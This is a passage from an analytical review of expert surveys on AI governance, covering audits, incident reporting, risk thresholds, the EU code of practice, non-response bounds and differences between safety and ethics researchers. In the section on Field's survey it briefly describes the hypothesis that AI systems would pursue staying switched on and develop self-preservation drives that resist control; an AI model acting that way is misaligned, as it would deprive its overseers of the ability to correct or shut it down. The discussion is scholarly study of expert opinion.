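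Experts commented more favorably on incident reporting. Many compared it with aviation's reporting systems, and several wanted it to cover near misses. One warned that whoever receives the reports could get too much information.

Only 24 of the 76 respondents commented on feasibility, so the responses don't show how common these doubts were. But the doubts suggest that an audit with the same legal form for both agendas could still be worse at finding bias than at finding dangerous capabilities.

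### Ten places for 27 measures

In the top-ten task, each expert could choose only ten of the 27 measures. The share of experts who chose a measure ranged from 9% for unlearning to 64% for audits, while the ratings for weapons risks ranged from 46% to 91%. Incident reporting dropped to second place with 55%, followed by whistleblower protection (54%) and pre-deployment assessment (53%).

With 76 respondents, the standard error around the 37% random baseline is about 5.5 points. Five measures beat the baseline by more than two standard errors: the four just mentioned and, barely, risk-focused governance structures such as a board risk committee and an internal audit team (49%).

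Uuk and colleagues recommend eight priority measures: these five, plus risk thresholds (45%), the outside check on testing (45%) and filtering (42%). These last three were mostly rated well, but their places in the top ten are hard to distinguish from chance.

Researcher access fell furthest when experts had to choose their top ten measures. Deep access, which might include a model's internals or training data, was rated highest of all the measures against bias, but only 39% of experts put it in their top ten. Bans on high-stakes uses of AI did better in this task than in the ratings. Only 41% of experts thought bans would reduce bias and 55% thought they would reduce weapons risks, but 46% put them in their top ten.

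An expert who has already chosen audits may think researcher access would achieve much the same thing, and so pick a different measure instead. Uuk and colleagues thought that bans might work better alongside other measures, but they also acknowledged that respondents may have answered a long survey inconsistently. Either way, a high rating alone is a poor guide to which measures these experts would put first.

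### Where safety and discrimination experts part ways

The top-ten task is also the only part of the published results with a breakdown by field. The percentages here are shares of each group:

| Measure in the top ten | AI safety (29 people) | Discrimination and bias (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | 22 (76%) | 8 (57%) |
| Incident reporting | 20 (69%) | 9 (64%) |
| Whistleblower protection | 15 (52%) | 8 (57%) |
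| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 15 (52%) | 6 (43%) |
| Risk thresholds | 16 (55%) | 7 (50%) |
| Release in stages | 17 (59%) | 3 (21%) |
| Information security | 15 (52%) | 2 (14%) |
| Transparency to a regulator about decisions | 6 (21%) | 8 (57%) |
| Basic access for vetted researchers | 6 (21%) | 8 (57%) |
| Risk assessment before training | 2 (7%) | 7 (50%) |

With 14 people, each answer moves the discrimination group's figure by 7 points. If all 14 had picked at random, eight or more would have chosen any given measure about one time in ten. The 57% for audits, or eight people, is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that discrimination experts favour them. The overall support for audits does not come only from the safety experts, since without them audits would still be on 57% of the remaining 47 lists. Thresholds would fall to 38%, almost exactly the random baseline.

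The last five rows contain the largest disagreements. All five differences are significant at the usual 5% level under Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, and none of the other 22 are. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 27 comparisons. Only the gap on risk assessment before training, with a p-value of about 0.003, comes close to remaining significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

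These gaps make sense, but a larger sample is needed to confirm them. Safety experts favored measures that contain a dangerous model by guarding it and releasing it slowly. Discrimination experts preferred to let regulators and researchers see what a company is doing, and to assess risks before training starts. Developers choose the data at that stage, and much bias comes from the data.

Both groups chose audits and incident reporting, but their other choices differed. A law with only the shared measures would leave out others that each group thinks are important.

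### Effective under ideal conditions

Respondents were asked to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and competently overseen. This assumption matters especially when judging whether the same measures work against both bias and catastrophic risk. The written doubts about audits concern whether auditors can find bias at all and whether they would be independent enough to report it, but respondents who followed the instructions had to set most of those doubts aside. If auditors are better at finding one kind of risk than the other, assuming good execution makes audits look more equally effective against the two than they are. Several participants complained that effectiveness depended on significant "ifs".

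The survey also left out costs. Audits can help with both bias and catastrophic risk, but an auditor who spends a week testing for help with weapons has less time to test for discrimination. Uuk and colleagues warn that their percentages are not endorsements.

Respondents also didn't say how *much* a measure would reduce a risk. Someone who expected audits to prevent half of all weapons-related misuse and a twentieth of discrimination could have answered "strongly agree" to both. In a later study, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic outcomes from 24 risks under existing practices, and again if organisations and governments made cost-effective efforts to address them. Comparing the two estimates can show how much difference experts expect those efforts to make together, but not how much of it would come from audits or incident reporting.

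Uuk and two of his five co-authors worked at the survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group with an interest in showing that experts consider strict measures effective and feasible. This is a reason for caution about the choice of measures and invitees, and about the overall level of agreement. It is a less convincing explanation for why the same respondents rated audits and capability restrictions so differently on bias.

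### What the EU code took up

Uuk and colleagues wrote for the people drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission says the code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

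That chapter contains versions of most of the survey's leading measures:

- **Audits.** Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, for a model "similarly safe" to one that already complies and for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. There had been talk of dropping the requirement, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.
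- **Pre-deployment assessment.** Before putting a model on the market, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report on its risks and what the company has done about them, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.
- **Incident reporting.** Companies must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, BCLP adds.
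- **Thresholds.** Companies must decide before deployment what level of risk is acceptable. In the survey, a standards body or regulator would have drawn the line.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does not independently confirm the survey, because the chapter's vice-chairs include Marta Ziosi, who answered the survey, and Markus Anderljung, who reviewed the paper. It is also unclear whether the survey changed anything. The chairs' statement, on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, says that the Commission appointed them nine months earlier, which was before the paper came out in November 2024. AI companies had also promised the White House outside testing and information sharing in 2023.

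The code also shows how a shared measure can serve one agenda more than the other. It requires every signatory to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, though companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

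## Does the agreement depend on which experts are asked?

Noemi Dreksler and Markus Anderljung both worked on the 2023 lab survey and the 2024 survey of risk measures. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but the surveys could have found agreement because people in the same circle were questioning each other.

The survey may have missed experts with doubts because they didn't reply or because the researchers never invited them. One can calculate the most that missing replies could have changed the results, but that calculation doesn't cover experts who were never invited.

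### How much could the missing replies matter?

In the 2023 survey, 50 of the 51 respondents wanted labs to commission outside audits, and 41 invitees didn't respond. Support among all 92 invitees would be 54% if those 41 all opposed audits and 99% if they all favoured them, so most invitees wanted audits whatever the nonrespondents thought. The same is true of 16 of the 30 compulsory statements, including risk assessment before deployment (at least 54%), incident reporting (53%) and pausing when dangerous capabilities appear (51%). Support for notifying a state actor before deployment, however, could have been as low as 40%.

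The 2024 survey leaves a much wider range of possible agreement, because only 76 of 303 invitees replied. Of those 76, 91% agreed that incident reporting would reduce weapons risks, but the share among all 303 could be anywhere from 23% to 98%.

These figures are worst cases. The 23% would be right only if none of the 227 people who didn't complete the 2024 survey agreed, even though the researchers had chosen them by the same criteria as the 76 who completed it. A less extreme but still pessimistic assumption is that non-respondents were half as likely to agree. Support for audits would then still be 76% in the 2023 survey, but would fall from 91% to 57%, a modest majority, in the 2024 survey.

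Uuk and colleagues suggest that replies were missing because the survey ran in August, many invitees were senior and busy, and the questionnaire was long enough that 29 people gave up partway through. These reasons have little to do with opinions about AI, although some people might also have stopped because they disliked the survey's premise.

Their figures also allow a rough check on which groups stayed away. About 27% of the invited AI safety experts replied, as did about 27% of the invited specialists in discrimination and bias. Industry staff replied less often, with 6 replies from about 52 people (12%), compared with 28% for everyone else. At the higher rate, about nine more of them would have replied. Even if all nine had rejected incident reporting, agreement would have fallen only from 91% to 81%, so the shortage of industry staff is at most a small part of the explanation. Sceptics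 within each group may still have been more likely to decline, which a comparison of job titles can't show.

### Would a different mix of sectors have changed the 2023 result?

Staff at AGI labs made up nearly half of the 2023 respondents, but they did not drive the overall score. Schuett and colleagues published mean scores of 1.54 for labs, 1.16 for academia and 1.36 for civil society. Weighting the three groups equally gives 1.35, compared with 1.39 for the full sample. The same calculation using the scores for individual statements, which don't match the published means, gives about 1.40.

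No other weighting would change much either, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the group means. Whatever the proportions of lab staff, academics and campaigners, the overall mean would be at least 1.16, a little above "somewhat agree".

However, reweighting only changes how much each respondent counts. The academics in the sample were there because they worked on AGI safety and governance. Those who agreed to be named include a member of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Stuart Russell, one of the best-known advocates of AI safety research. The sample didn't include a typical professor of computer vision, and reweighting can't add the views of people who weren't surveyed. Schuett and colleagues recognised this and suggested that later surveys include more junior and less well-known people. They also suggested including people from safety engineering,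 organisation studies, human-computer interaction and the social study of technology, and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

So the mix of sectors matters little, but it is unclear how people outside this group would have answered. Nobody seems to have asked them about the same 50 statements, though several surveys have asked related questions of a broader range of AI researchers.

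### Do AI researchers at large agree?

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed machine-learning researchers in autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. They emailed 3,030 people whose papers had been accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. This is a very different way of choosing people, because someone who had published on image recognition could be included without ever having thought about governance.

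One question was about pre-publication review, described to respondents as a strong norm or policy at research institutions, including companies and universities, of seriously discussing the ethical implications before publishing. Fifty-nine percent agreed and 20% agreed strongly. In the 2023 survey, 98% agreed, and 75% strongly, that AGI labs should review research for potential harms before publishing it.

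The choice of respondents doesn't account for the whole 39-point gap. The 2019 question covered universities, so academics were judging a rule for their own papers, while the 2023 statement applied only to a few large companies. The wording also differed, and a lot happened in AI between the two surveys. But Zhang and colleagues also found that people who knew more about AI safety, or who wanted the field to give it more priority, were significantly more likely to support the review. If that's right, a list of people with a record in AI safety will produce more agreement than a list of conference authors, even with identical questions. This is the best direct evidence that the choice of experts raised the 2023 scores, though it doesn't show by how much.

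Zhang and colleagues also compared the people who replied with those who didn't. Respondents had somewhat less-cited work and were more likely to be academics, but the gender balance was almost the same (91% men among respondents, 89% among non-respondents). The researchers saw no worrying bias. Their check was better than most, but it used only publicly available information, so it couldn't show whether the two groups held different opinions on measures such as pre-publication review.

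A team at University College London surveyed a far larger group in June and July 2024. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified 165,226 researchers with papers posted since 2020 in four AI categories of the preprint site arXiv, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The paper's 7.6% response rate counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, but its analysis covers only 4,260, about 4.3% of those invited. Of these 4,260, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The survey was available only in English.

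A sample of 4,260 sounds far more convincing than one of 51, and against chance error it is. It does nothing about non-response, as the worst-case ranges show:

| Survey | Invited | Analysed | Item on a measure or rule | Agreement | Possible range among all invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 92 | 51 (55%) | Labs should commission audits | 98% | 54–99% |
| Uuk and colleagues | 303 | 76 (25%) | Incident reporting would reduce weapons risks | 91% | 23–98% |
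| Zhang and colleagues | 3,030 | 524 (17%) | Institutions should review research before publication | 59% | 10–93% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 (4%) | Training on public data needs permission or an opt-out | 65% | 3–99% |

The smallest survey has the narrowest range but also the most selective list of invitees, so readers must choose between knowing a lot about a hand-picked group and knowing much less about a broad one.

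O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask about audits, pre-release testing or incident reporting. Their most specific question was about training data, the text and images from which a model learns. A quarter of researchers thought companies should be free to use anything publicly available. Most wanted limits but disagreed about which. Among academics, 47% thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission, as did 43% of industry researchers, and roughly a fifth of all respondents preferred to let creators opt out. Respondents had to choose between rules, so a tendency to agree with every proposal can't explain the result.

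The small difference between academics and industry researchers is striking because a permission rule would cost companies a lot of money. In a separate survey of the UK public, only 37% chose explicit permission, a smaller share than among researchers, but 25% answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Excluding those answers, about 49% of the public chose explicit permission, the same as academics.

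Researchers at large may differ most from the governance specialists on open-source release. In the 2023 survey, 84% agreed that labs should not open-source powerful models unless they can show that doing so is safe enough. Most of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that "advanced AI models should be open-source". The two positions are compatible, because a person can favour openness by default and still want an exception for dangerous models. The London survey also left "open source" undefined. Still, a legislator who had read only one of the surveys would get the wrong idea of what "AI experts" want.

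Two-thirds of the London respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their real-world impacts. This is closer to a principle than to a measure, since "responsible" could mean anything from legally liable to only morally responsible.

In Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023), computer science professors at leading US research universities preferred a new federal "Department of AI" or a global regulator to leaving AI to Congress, the White House or the private sector. They agreed that AI needs regulation, though they were split on whether it will escape human control. This is evidence that support for regulation extends beyond people who fear losing control, but it doesn't show what the new department should require.

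### Concern about catastrophe, from people who disagree about it

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined how far AI researchers at large share the safety community's worries. Researchers who do might be expected to back the community's measures too, but none of the survey's nine opinion statements was about a governance measure. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, along with about a hundred doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. About 10% responded, and 9% of the 111 respondents were safety researchers.

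About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but far fewer knew the arguments behind that concern. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. According to the paper's abstract, 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

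The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one cluster tended to see AI as a tool that people can control. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. Respondents in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected drives for self-preservation to emerge. Most of the correlations were moderate, so the clusters describe tendencies rather than strictly separate groups.

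Respondents on both sides of this division tended to agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the detailed results, 77% agreed with this, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% (77 + 43 − 100) agreed with both. A person can think a risk is exaggerated and still want somebody to look into it, so agreeing that researchers should be concerned commits people to little. On the same five-point scale, safety researchers and academics differed fairly little on whether researchers should be concerned, averaging 4.7 and 4.0. They differed more on whether people overstate the risks, averaging 1.6 and 3.3. There were only about ten safety researchers, so the exact numbers are imprecise, but a survey that asked only whether researchers should be concerned would have missed most of the disagreement.

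Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from rejecting its arguments. If so, agreement on safety measures should grow as more researchers learn about the subject. The evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.30 with the belief that people can always turn AI off, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. It correlated at only 0.09 with the belief that researchers should be concerned. The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

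Field tested directly whether more information would produce consensus. Respondents each read one of four short texts, three warning of dangers from advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI, then rated the statements again. Their views barely changed. The results do not support the idea, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect because one short passage may have little influence and only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per text.

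O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them. Malicious use was the most common answer (11%), followed by misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Just 3% named existential risk, and the paper presents this result as a corrective to the safety community's focus on speculative dangers.

That conclusion goes a little too far, because a question about the single greatest worry doesn't measure how many people worry about something at all. A respondent who feared misinformation most might still have agreed with Field's statement about catastrophe. In the same table, only 4.5% of respondents named bias, the ethics community's best-known concern, and about 4% each named privacy and inequality, which are also on its agenda. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI does what people want, got 4%. Most AI researchers name neither community's main worry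 first. Any agreement between safety and ethics specialists would therefore be between two unusual minorities, both of which may want stricter rules than their colleagues do.

Two surveys of AI researchers found a substantial minority in favour of moving as fast as possible. In the London survey, 29% favoured developing AI as quickly as possible and four in ten rejected it, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. Among Field's respondents, who answered a similar question about AGI, 23% wanted it as soon as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. By contrast, only two of the 51 respondents to the 2023 survey objected to increasing the size of training runs only gradually.

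### Experts and the public

Researchers tend to be more optimistic than the public about what AI will do. In the London survey, only 9% thought that the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public in an official 2023 survey. But optimism about the technology doesn't seem to mean opposition to regulation. In 2025 the Pew Research Center compared 1,013 AI experts with the US public. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic but shared the public's desire for more regulation.

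Experts who agree that there should be more regulation may still disagree about who should do the checking. In Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, AI experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies will use AI responsibly. Sector made little difference to the average score in the 2023 survey, but it clearly matters for trust in companies. A panel of academics would probably be less willing than a panel of industry researchers to let a company test its own models, even if everyone on both panels supported testing.

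Trust in governments and international bodies varies too. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The researchers gave the United Nations 1.74, while the US public gave it 1.06 in a 2018 survey. Researchers working in the US gave the US military 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the public. Even if both groups supported reporting AI incidents to "the authorities", they would probably name different ones.

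*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) reports that researchers in the London survey also differed from the public over who should ensure that people use AI safely. The researchers wanted the public involved once the technology is in use rather than while developers decide what to build. Some ethics researchers would reject that, since they want affected communities to have a say before a system exists.

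### The missing survey of ethics scholars

A proper comparison of the two communities would give the same list of governance measures to separate samples of AI ethics scholars and AI safety researchers. No such survey appears to have been published. The closest is the top-ten task in the 2024 survey, which allows a comparison of 29 safety experts with 14 specialists in discrimination and bias, but its list of measures came mostly from the safety agenda.

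*Studying People to Study AI*, the 2026 study of experts from both fields, can fill a small part of the gap. Its 93 survey respondents described their main area of research as technical (32), sociotechnical (26), governance (25) or normative, meaning philosophical and ethical (10). They rated how soon the harm in four scenarios might come and how serious the risk was. The scenarios included people losing skills by relying on AI, biased decisions and human extinction.

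Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers rated the seriousness of the harms similarly. The only significant difference was that governance researchers expected the harms sooner. The study left the normative group out of these tests because it was so small. Respondents overall put both biased decisions and human extinction on the higher-risk side. These results don't fit the idea of two camps that each dismiss the risk that concerns the other.

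They differed more over how to study the problems. Sociotechnical researchers favoured research with human participants, such as trying out a safeguard on real users, over methods without them, such as automated tests. Technical researchers' preference for human participants was significantly weaker. This could matter for audits, because one expert who supports an outside audit of a model may picture automated tests, while another pictures a study of the model's users.

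The respondents were probably friendlier to each other than the two fields are as a whole. Most came through a conference meant to bring the fields together, and someone who regards the other side as a distraction has little reason to attend. With about 30 people in a group, the tests would have missed moderate differences. The study had no question about governance measures, so it can't show whether people who agree on the seriousness of a risk would also agree on a law.

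It also shows why the missing survey would be awkward to run. Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one area of research. Anyone comparing "safety" with "ethics" would have to decide which group to put them in, and that choice could make the divide look wider or narrower. One solution is to recruit from publication venues, for example by inviting people who have published at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, and people who have published on AI alignment. Respondents could then say for themselves how far they belong to each side.

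Detecting a difference between the two groups does not require a large survey. If 90% of one group and 70% of the other support a measure, a survey needs about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If support is 90% and 80%, it needs about 200 in each. At a 10% response rate, this means inviting roughly 600 or 2,000 people per group, far fewer than the almost 100,000 people the London team emailed.

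## Does expert agreement last when the questions get specific?

If vague wording produced the high scores in the expert surveys, support should drop as the questions get more specific. The cleanest test is to ask the same people about both general and detailed statements.

One early survey asked about fairly specific goals, but it can't settle whether expert agreement lasts. In October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the think tank Rethink Priorities invited 229 people who knew about "longtermist" AI governance, which aims to protect the long-run future, to take its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. The 107 who replied said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, all more specific than reducing the risk of AI accidents but broader than a single intervention. Asking about funding comes closer to measuring priorities than asking about a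 statement of what labs should do. However, Rethink Priorities releases the results only to people who request access, and a panel of longtermists would show little about the ethics community's views anyway.

A 2024 survey on thresholds for advanced AI is a much better test.

### What a threshold is

A threshold is a point, set in advance, beyond which somebody has to do more about a risk. It draws a line through something continuous, like the number of hot days that make a heatwave, an example from OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (the OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries). Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts about four kinds:

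- A **compute threshold** is an amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks.
- A **capability threshold** combines something a model can do with the safeguards that would be adequate for it.
- A **risk threshold** is a probability and severity of harm.
- A **red line** is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

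Suppose a government worries that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. With a compute threshold, it might require tests on every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. With a capability threshold, it might require strict filtering and security for any model that can guide a biology student through the lab work. With a risk threshold, it might forbid a release that has more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a thousand deaths. (The last two rules are invented.) Officials can measure compute fairly easily, but it is only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold addresses the danger directly, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability.

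### Who answered

Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI policy experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. In September and October 2024, 166 of them rated at least some of the 98 statements, and 116 finished the survey. Academia, the public sector, companies and civil society each supplied between a fifth and a quarter of the respondents. This mix was broader than in the 2023 survey of lab practices, which had no respondents from government. However, Jonas Schuett led both surveys, and Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim worked on the first and answered the second.

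The questionnaire had no item on whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues concede that it may have implied that they are. It therefore tests whether people who take a measure for granted agree on its details.

### Agreement on principles, less on the settings

The published results are mostly mean scores, from −2 to 2, rather than agreement rates. But a mean limits what the rate can have been. A mean of 1.56 requires at least 78% to agree. Even if every supporter agreed strongly and everybody else chose "neither", 78% would be needed to reach it (2 × 0.78 = 1.56). The highest possible rate comes from the opposite case, in which supporters agree only somewhat and everybody else strongly disagrees. The ranges below apply to people who gave an opinion:

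| Statement (shortened) | Mean | Possible agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 | 78–100% |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 | 73–100% |
| Different types of threshold should play different roles | 1.13 | 57–100% |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 | 54–100% |
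| Training compute should define some thresholds | 0.28 | 14–76% |
| There should be two tiers of risk threshold | 0.02 | 1–67% |
| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 | 0–66% |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 | 0–53% |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 | 0–49% |

The least popular idea was that companies alone should set thresholds, with a mean of −1.43, so at least 71% disagreed. Respondents wanted several actors to share the job, but the only arrangement they clearly liked was a panel that included everyone. They were indifferent to the more specific version, in which governments set outer limits and companies choose their own thresholds within them.

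Agreement also fell when statements named a specific way to justify a risk threshold. The statement that thresholds "should be justified" scored 1.42. Justifying them by expert opinion scored 0.63, by comparison with other dangerous industries 0.61, and by weighing costs against benefits 0.59. Justifying them by the level of risk people accept in everyday life, such as when driving, scored −0.02.

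Some of the top scores seem to result from loose wording. "Thresholds should be future-proof" had a mean of 1.47, but "future-proof" can mean that a threshold should survive technological change or, nearly the opposite, that somebody should keep updating it. The questionnaire gave the second meaning after the phrase, but Schuett and colleagues think respondents may still have read it differently.

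Safeguards are a more serious case. Respondents agreed that a company should add safeguards when a model exceeds a capability threshold (1.23), but they also agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13). A rule requiring "adequate safeguards" would therefore have had wide support from these respondents, even though most of them thought nobody could yet say what it required. This is very close to Sunstein's "margin of safety", except that these experts seem to have known that they were leaving the difficult question of what counts as adequate for later.

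### Divided, or just unsure?

Schuett and colleagues describe their respondents as divided over training compute, how to set each type of threshold and how many there should be, though the disagreement seems milder than a split into two camps. The survey's answers varied most on whether compute should define some thresholds, with a standard deviation of 0.97. An even spread over the five possible answers would have given 1.41, and an even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would have given 2.

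Many respondents had no view on the number of thresholds. When asked whether there should be at least two tiers of compute threshold, 13.7% answered "I don't know" and 24.2% answered "neither agree nor disagree". The corresponding shares were 9.3% and 23.6% for two tiers of risk threshold, and 8.7% and 25.4% for more than two tiers.

The real shares of people who took no position were probably higher than the published ones. The published shares are consistent with a total of 161 people, about the number who answered the first question, but only 114 to 120 answered the questions about tiers. Of those who answered, just over half took no position on tiers of compute threshold, and a little under half took none on the other two statements. This matters to anyone drafting a rule, because people who don't know may accept a good proposal, while people who strongly disagree probably won't.

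There are signs of a real conflict between companies and everybody else. On using compute to identify systems that need further scrutiny, private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 and the others 0.79. Private-sector respondents were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). Similarly, lab staff in 2023 were less supportive than academics of notifying the state before a release.

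However, these comparisons seem to rest on only 12 people from the private sector and 33 others. The five private-sector means in the paper all match multiples of 1/12, as averages of 12 whole-number ratings would, and the five means for everyone else all match multiples of 1/33. With 98 statements, chance alone would also produce about five differences that pass the usual 5% significance test.

### When people write their own answers

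The OECD also ran a public consultation with six open-ended questions from July to October 2024. The 45 participants were not a representative sample of the public. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Sara Hooker, who had written a critique of compute thresholds.

Their views on compute were close to those of the experts in the survey, and their comments explain the lukewarm scores. Nineteen saw compute as a useful stand-in for what a model can do, 25 called it an imperfect guide to risk, and 14 warned that it would soon go out of date. Twenty-six thought compute thresholds should be used only alongside other kinds of threshold, three thought compute thresholds were enough on their own, and four strongly opposed them.

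The consultation differed more from the survey in what participants suggested. Fourteen proposed thresholds based on where a system operates and how many people it reaches, and 11 proposed thresholds based on its autonomy. The survey covered such factors in a single catch-all statement. A threshold based on reach could cover a hiring tool that millions of applicants encounter, even if a small company trained it cheaply, so this is one of the few proposals that fit the ethics community's concerns better than the safety community's.

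Participants also brought up outside checks less often than the survey results would suggest. Verifiability by outsiders was the survey's most popular statement, but only five of the 45 participants proposed compulsory third-party evaluation, through licences or certificates, for systems that exceed a threshold. Continuous monitoring (15) and accountability or liability (13) were more common. Participants who didn't mention outside verification don't necessarily oppose it, but the difference suggests that many people approve of it when they see it on a list and wouldn't ask for it first.

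### 93% for a standard, 36% for the favourite

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of security specialists, which 111 of the 350 people invited completed between April and July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, recruited the respondents through professional networks, and 87% of them had worked for the US government. The Future of Life Institute, which also sponsored the 2024 survey of risk measures, supported the project.

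One question was about the most effective way to regulate AI's cybersecurity risks. Cybersecurity Dive reported the split without mentioning that only the 42 people who took an optional section on cybersecurity answered it:

| Approach | Share | People (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal baseline plus rules for each sector | 36% | 15 |
| Rules for each sector | 31% | 13 |
| Compulsory federal requirements across all sectors | 26% | 11 |

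The report's headline figure, that 93% favour some regulatory standard, is the sum of these three groups. Nearly all respondents want a standard, but they split three ways over which one. With only 42 answers, the order of the three groups means little.

A pick-one question also exaggerates disagreement. The hybrid includes parts of both other options, so 26 of the 42 chose an approach with federal requirements and 28 chose one with sector rules. Many who chose one of the other two options might have accepted the hybrid, and a question about which approaches people found acceptable would probably have shown more agreement.

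Respondents were also more likely to support a measure than to believe it would work. Of the full sample, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons and 10% did not. But international coordination got the lowest effectiveness ratings of all the ways to reduce catastrophic risk, with only 44% rating it highly. Testing and evaluation got the highest. On the general balance between speed and safety, 38% chose "balanced", the vaguest answer, while 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed.

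### Responsible for what?

The 272 experts who estimated the chance of catastrophe from 24 AI risks also rated who should deal with each risk. They took part in a Delphi study, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which people give ratings and reasons, see what the others said and then revise their answers. This lets them clear up misunderstandings, but it also means that some of the final agreement comes from the procedure.

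*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments, regulators and standards organisations, highly or primarily responsible for most of the 24 risks. They thought users and people affected by AI were the most exposed to harm but had much less responsibility for preventing it. They agreed most about who was primarily responsible and less about who was "moderately responsible". This is partly a result of the scoring, because experts who disagree will usually produce a middling overall score.

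Saeri and colleagues defined "responsible" broadly, to cover obligation, ability and causal influence together, and several actors could be "primarily responsible" for the same risk. The thresholds survey included a narrower statement, that the job of finding and applying adequate safeguards should fall primarily to AI companies. It scored only 0.48 and produced one of the widest spreads of answers. The two groups of experts overlap only slightly, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the pattern in which more people agree that companies are responsible than agree that a particular job should fall primarily to them.

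Experts in the Delphi study also rated present and catastrophic harms as similarly severe. On a five-point scale, dangerous AI capabilities, competitive races between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, the concentration of power scored 3.47, and false information scored 3.44. Even with cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was above 10% for five risks from across both communities' agendas: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

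However, the scores depend partly on the scale, which defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. Unemployment could easily cause losses that large without killing anyone, so two equal scores may describe very different disasters. Experts also rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so the people who rated false information were not all the same people who rated weapons.

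Every respondent chose three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by concentration of power with 24%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so respondents favoured some risks over others but did not agree on a single priority.

### Which details cost agreement?

The thresholds survey contains something close to a controlled comparison, because respondents rated the same duties with different triggers:

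| If a model crosses a… | Tell an independent public body | Tell the government | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | 1.35 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Capability threshold | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.83 (if safeguards are inadequate) |
| Compute threshold | 0.79 | 0.65 | no item |

The statements about telling the government are all about equally specific, but the one about a compute threshold gets half as much support as the one about a red line, probably because experts doubt whether compute tracks danger. Detail can also raise support. A statement that let "unaccredited or accredited" auditors check for exceeded thresholds scored 0.46, while one that required accredited auditors scored 1.28.

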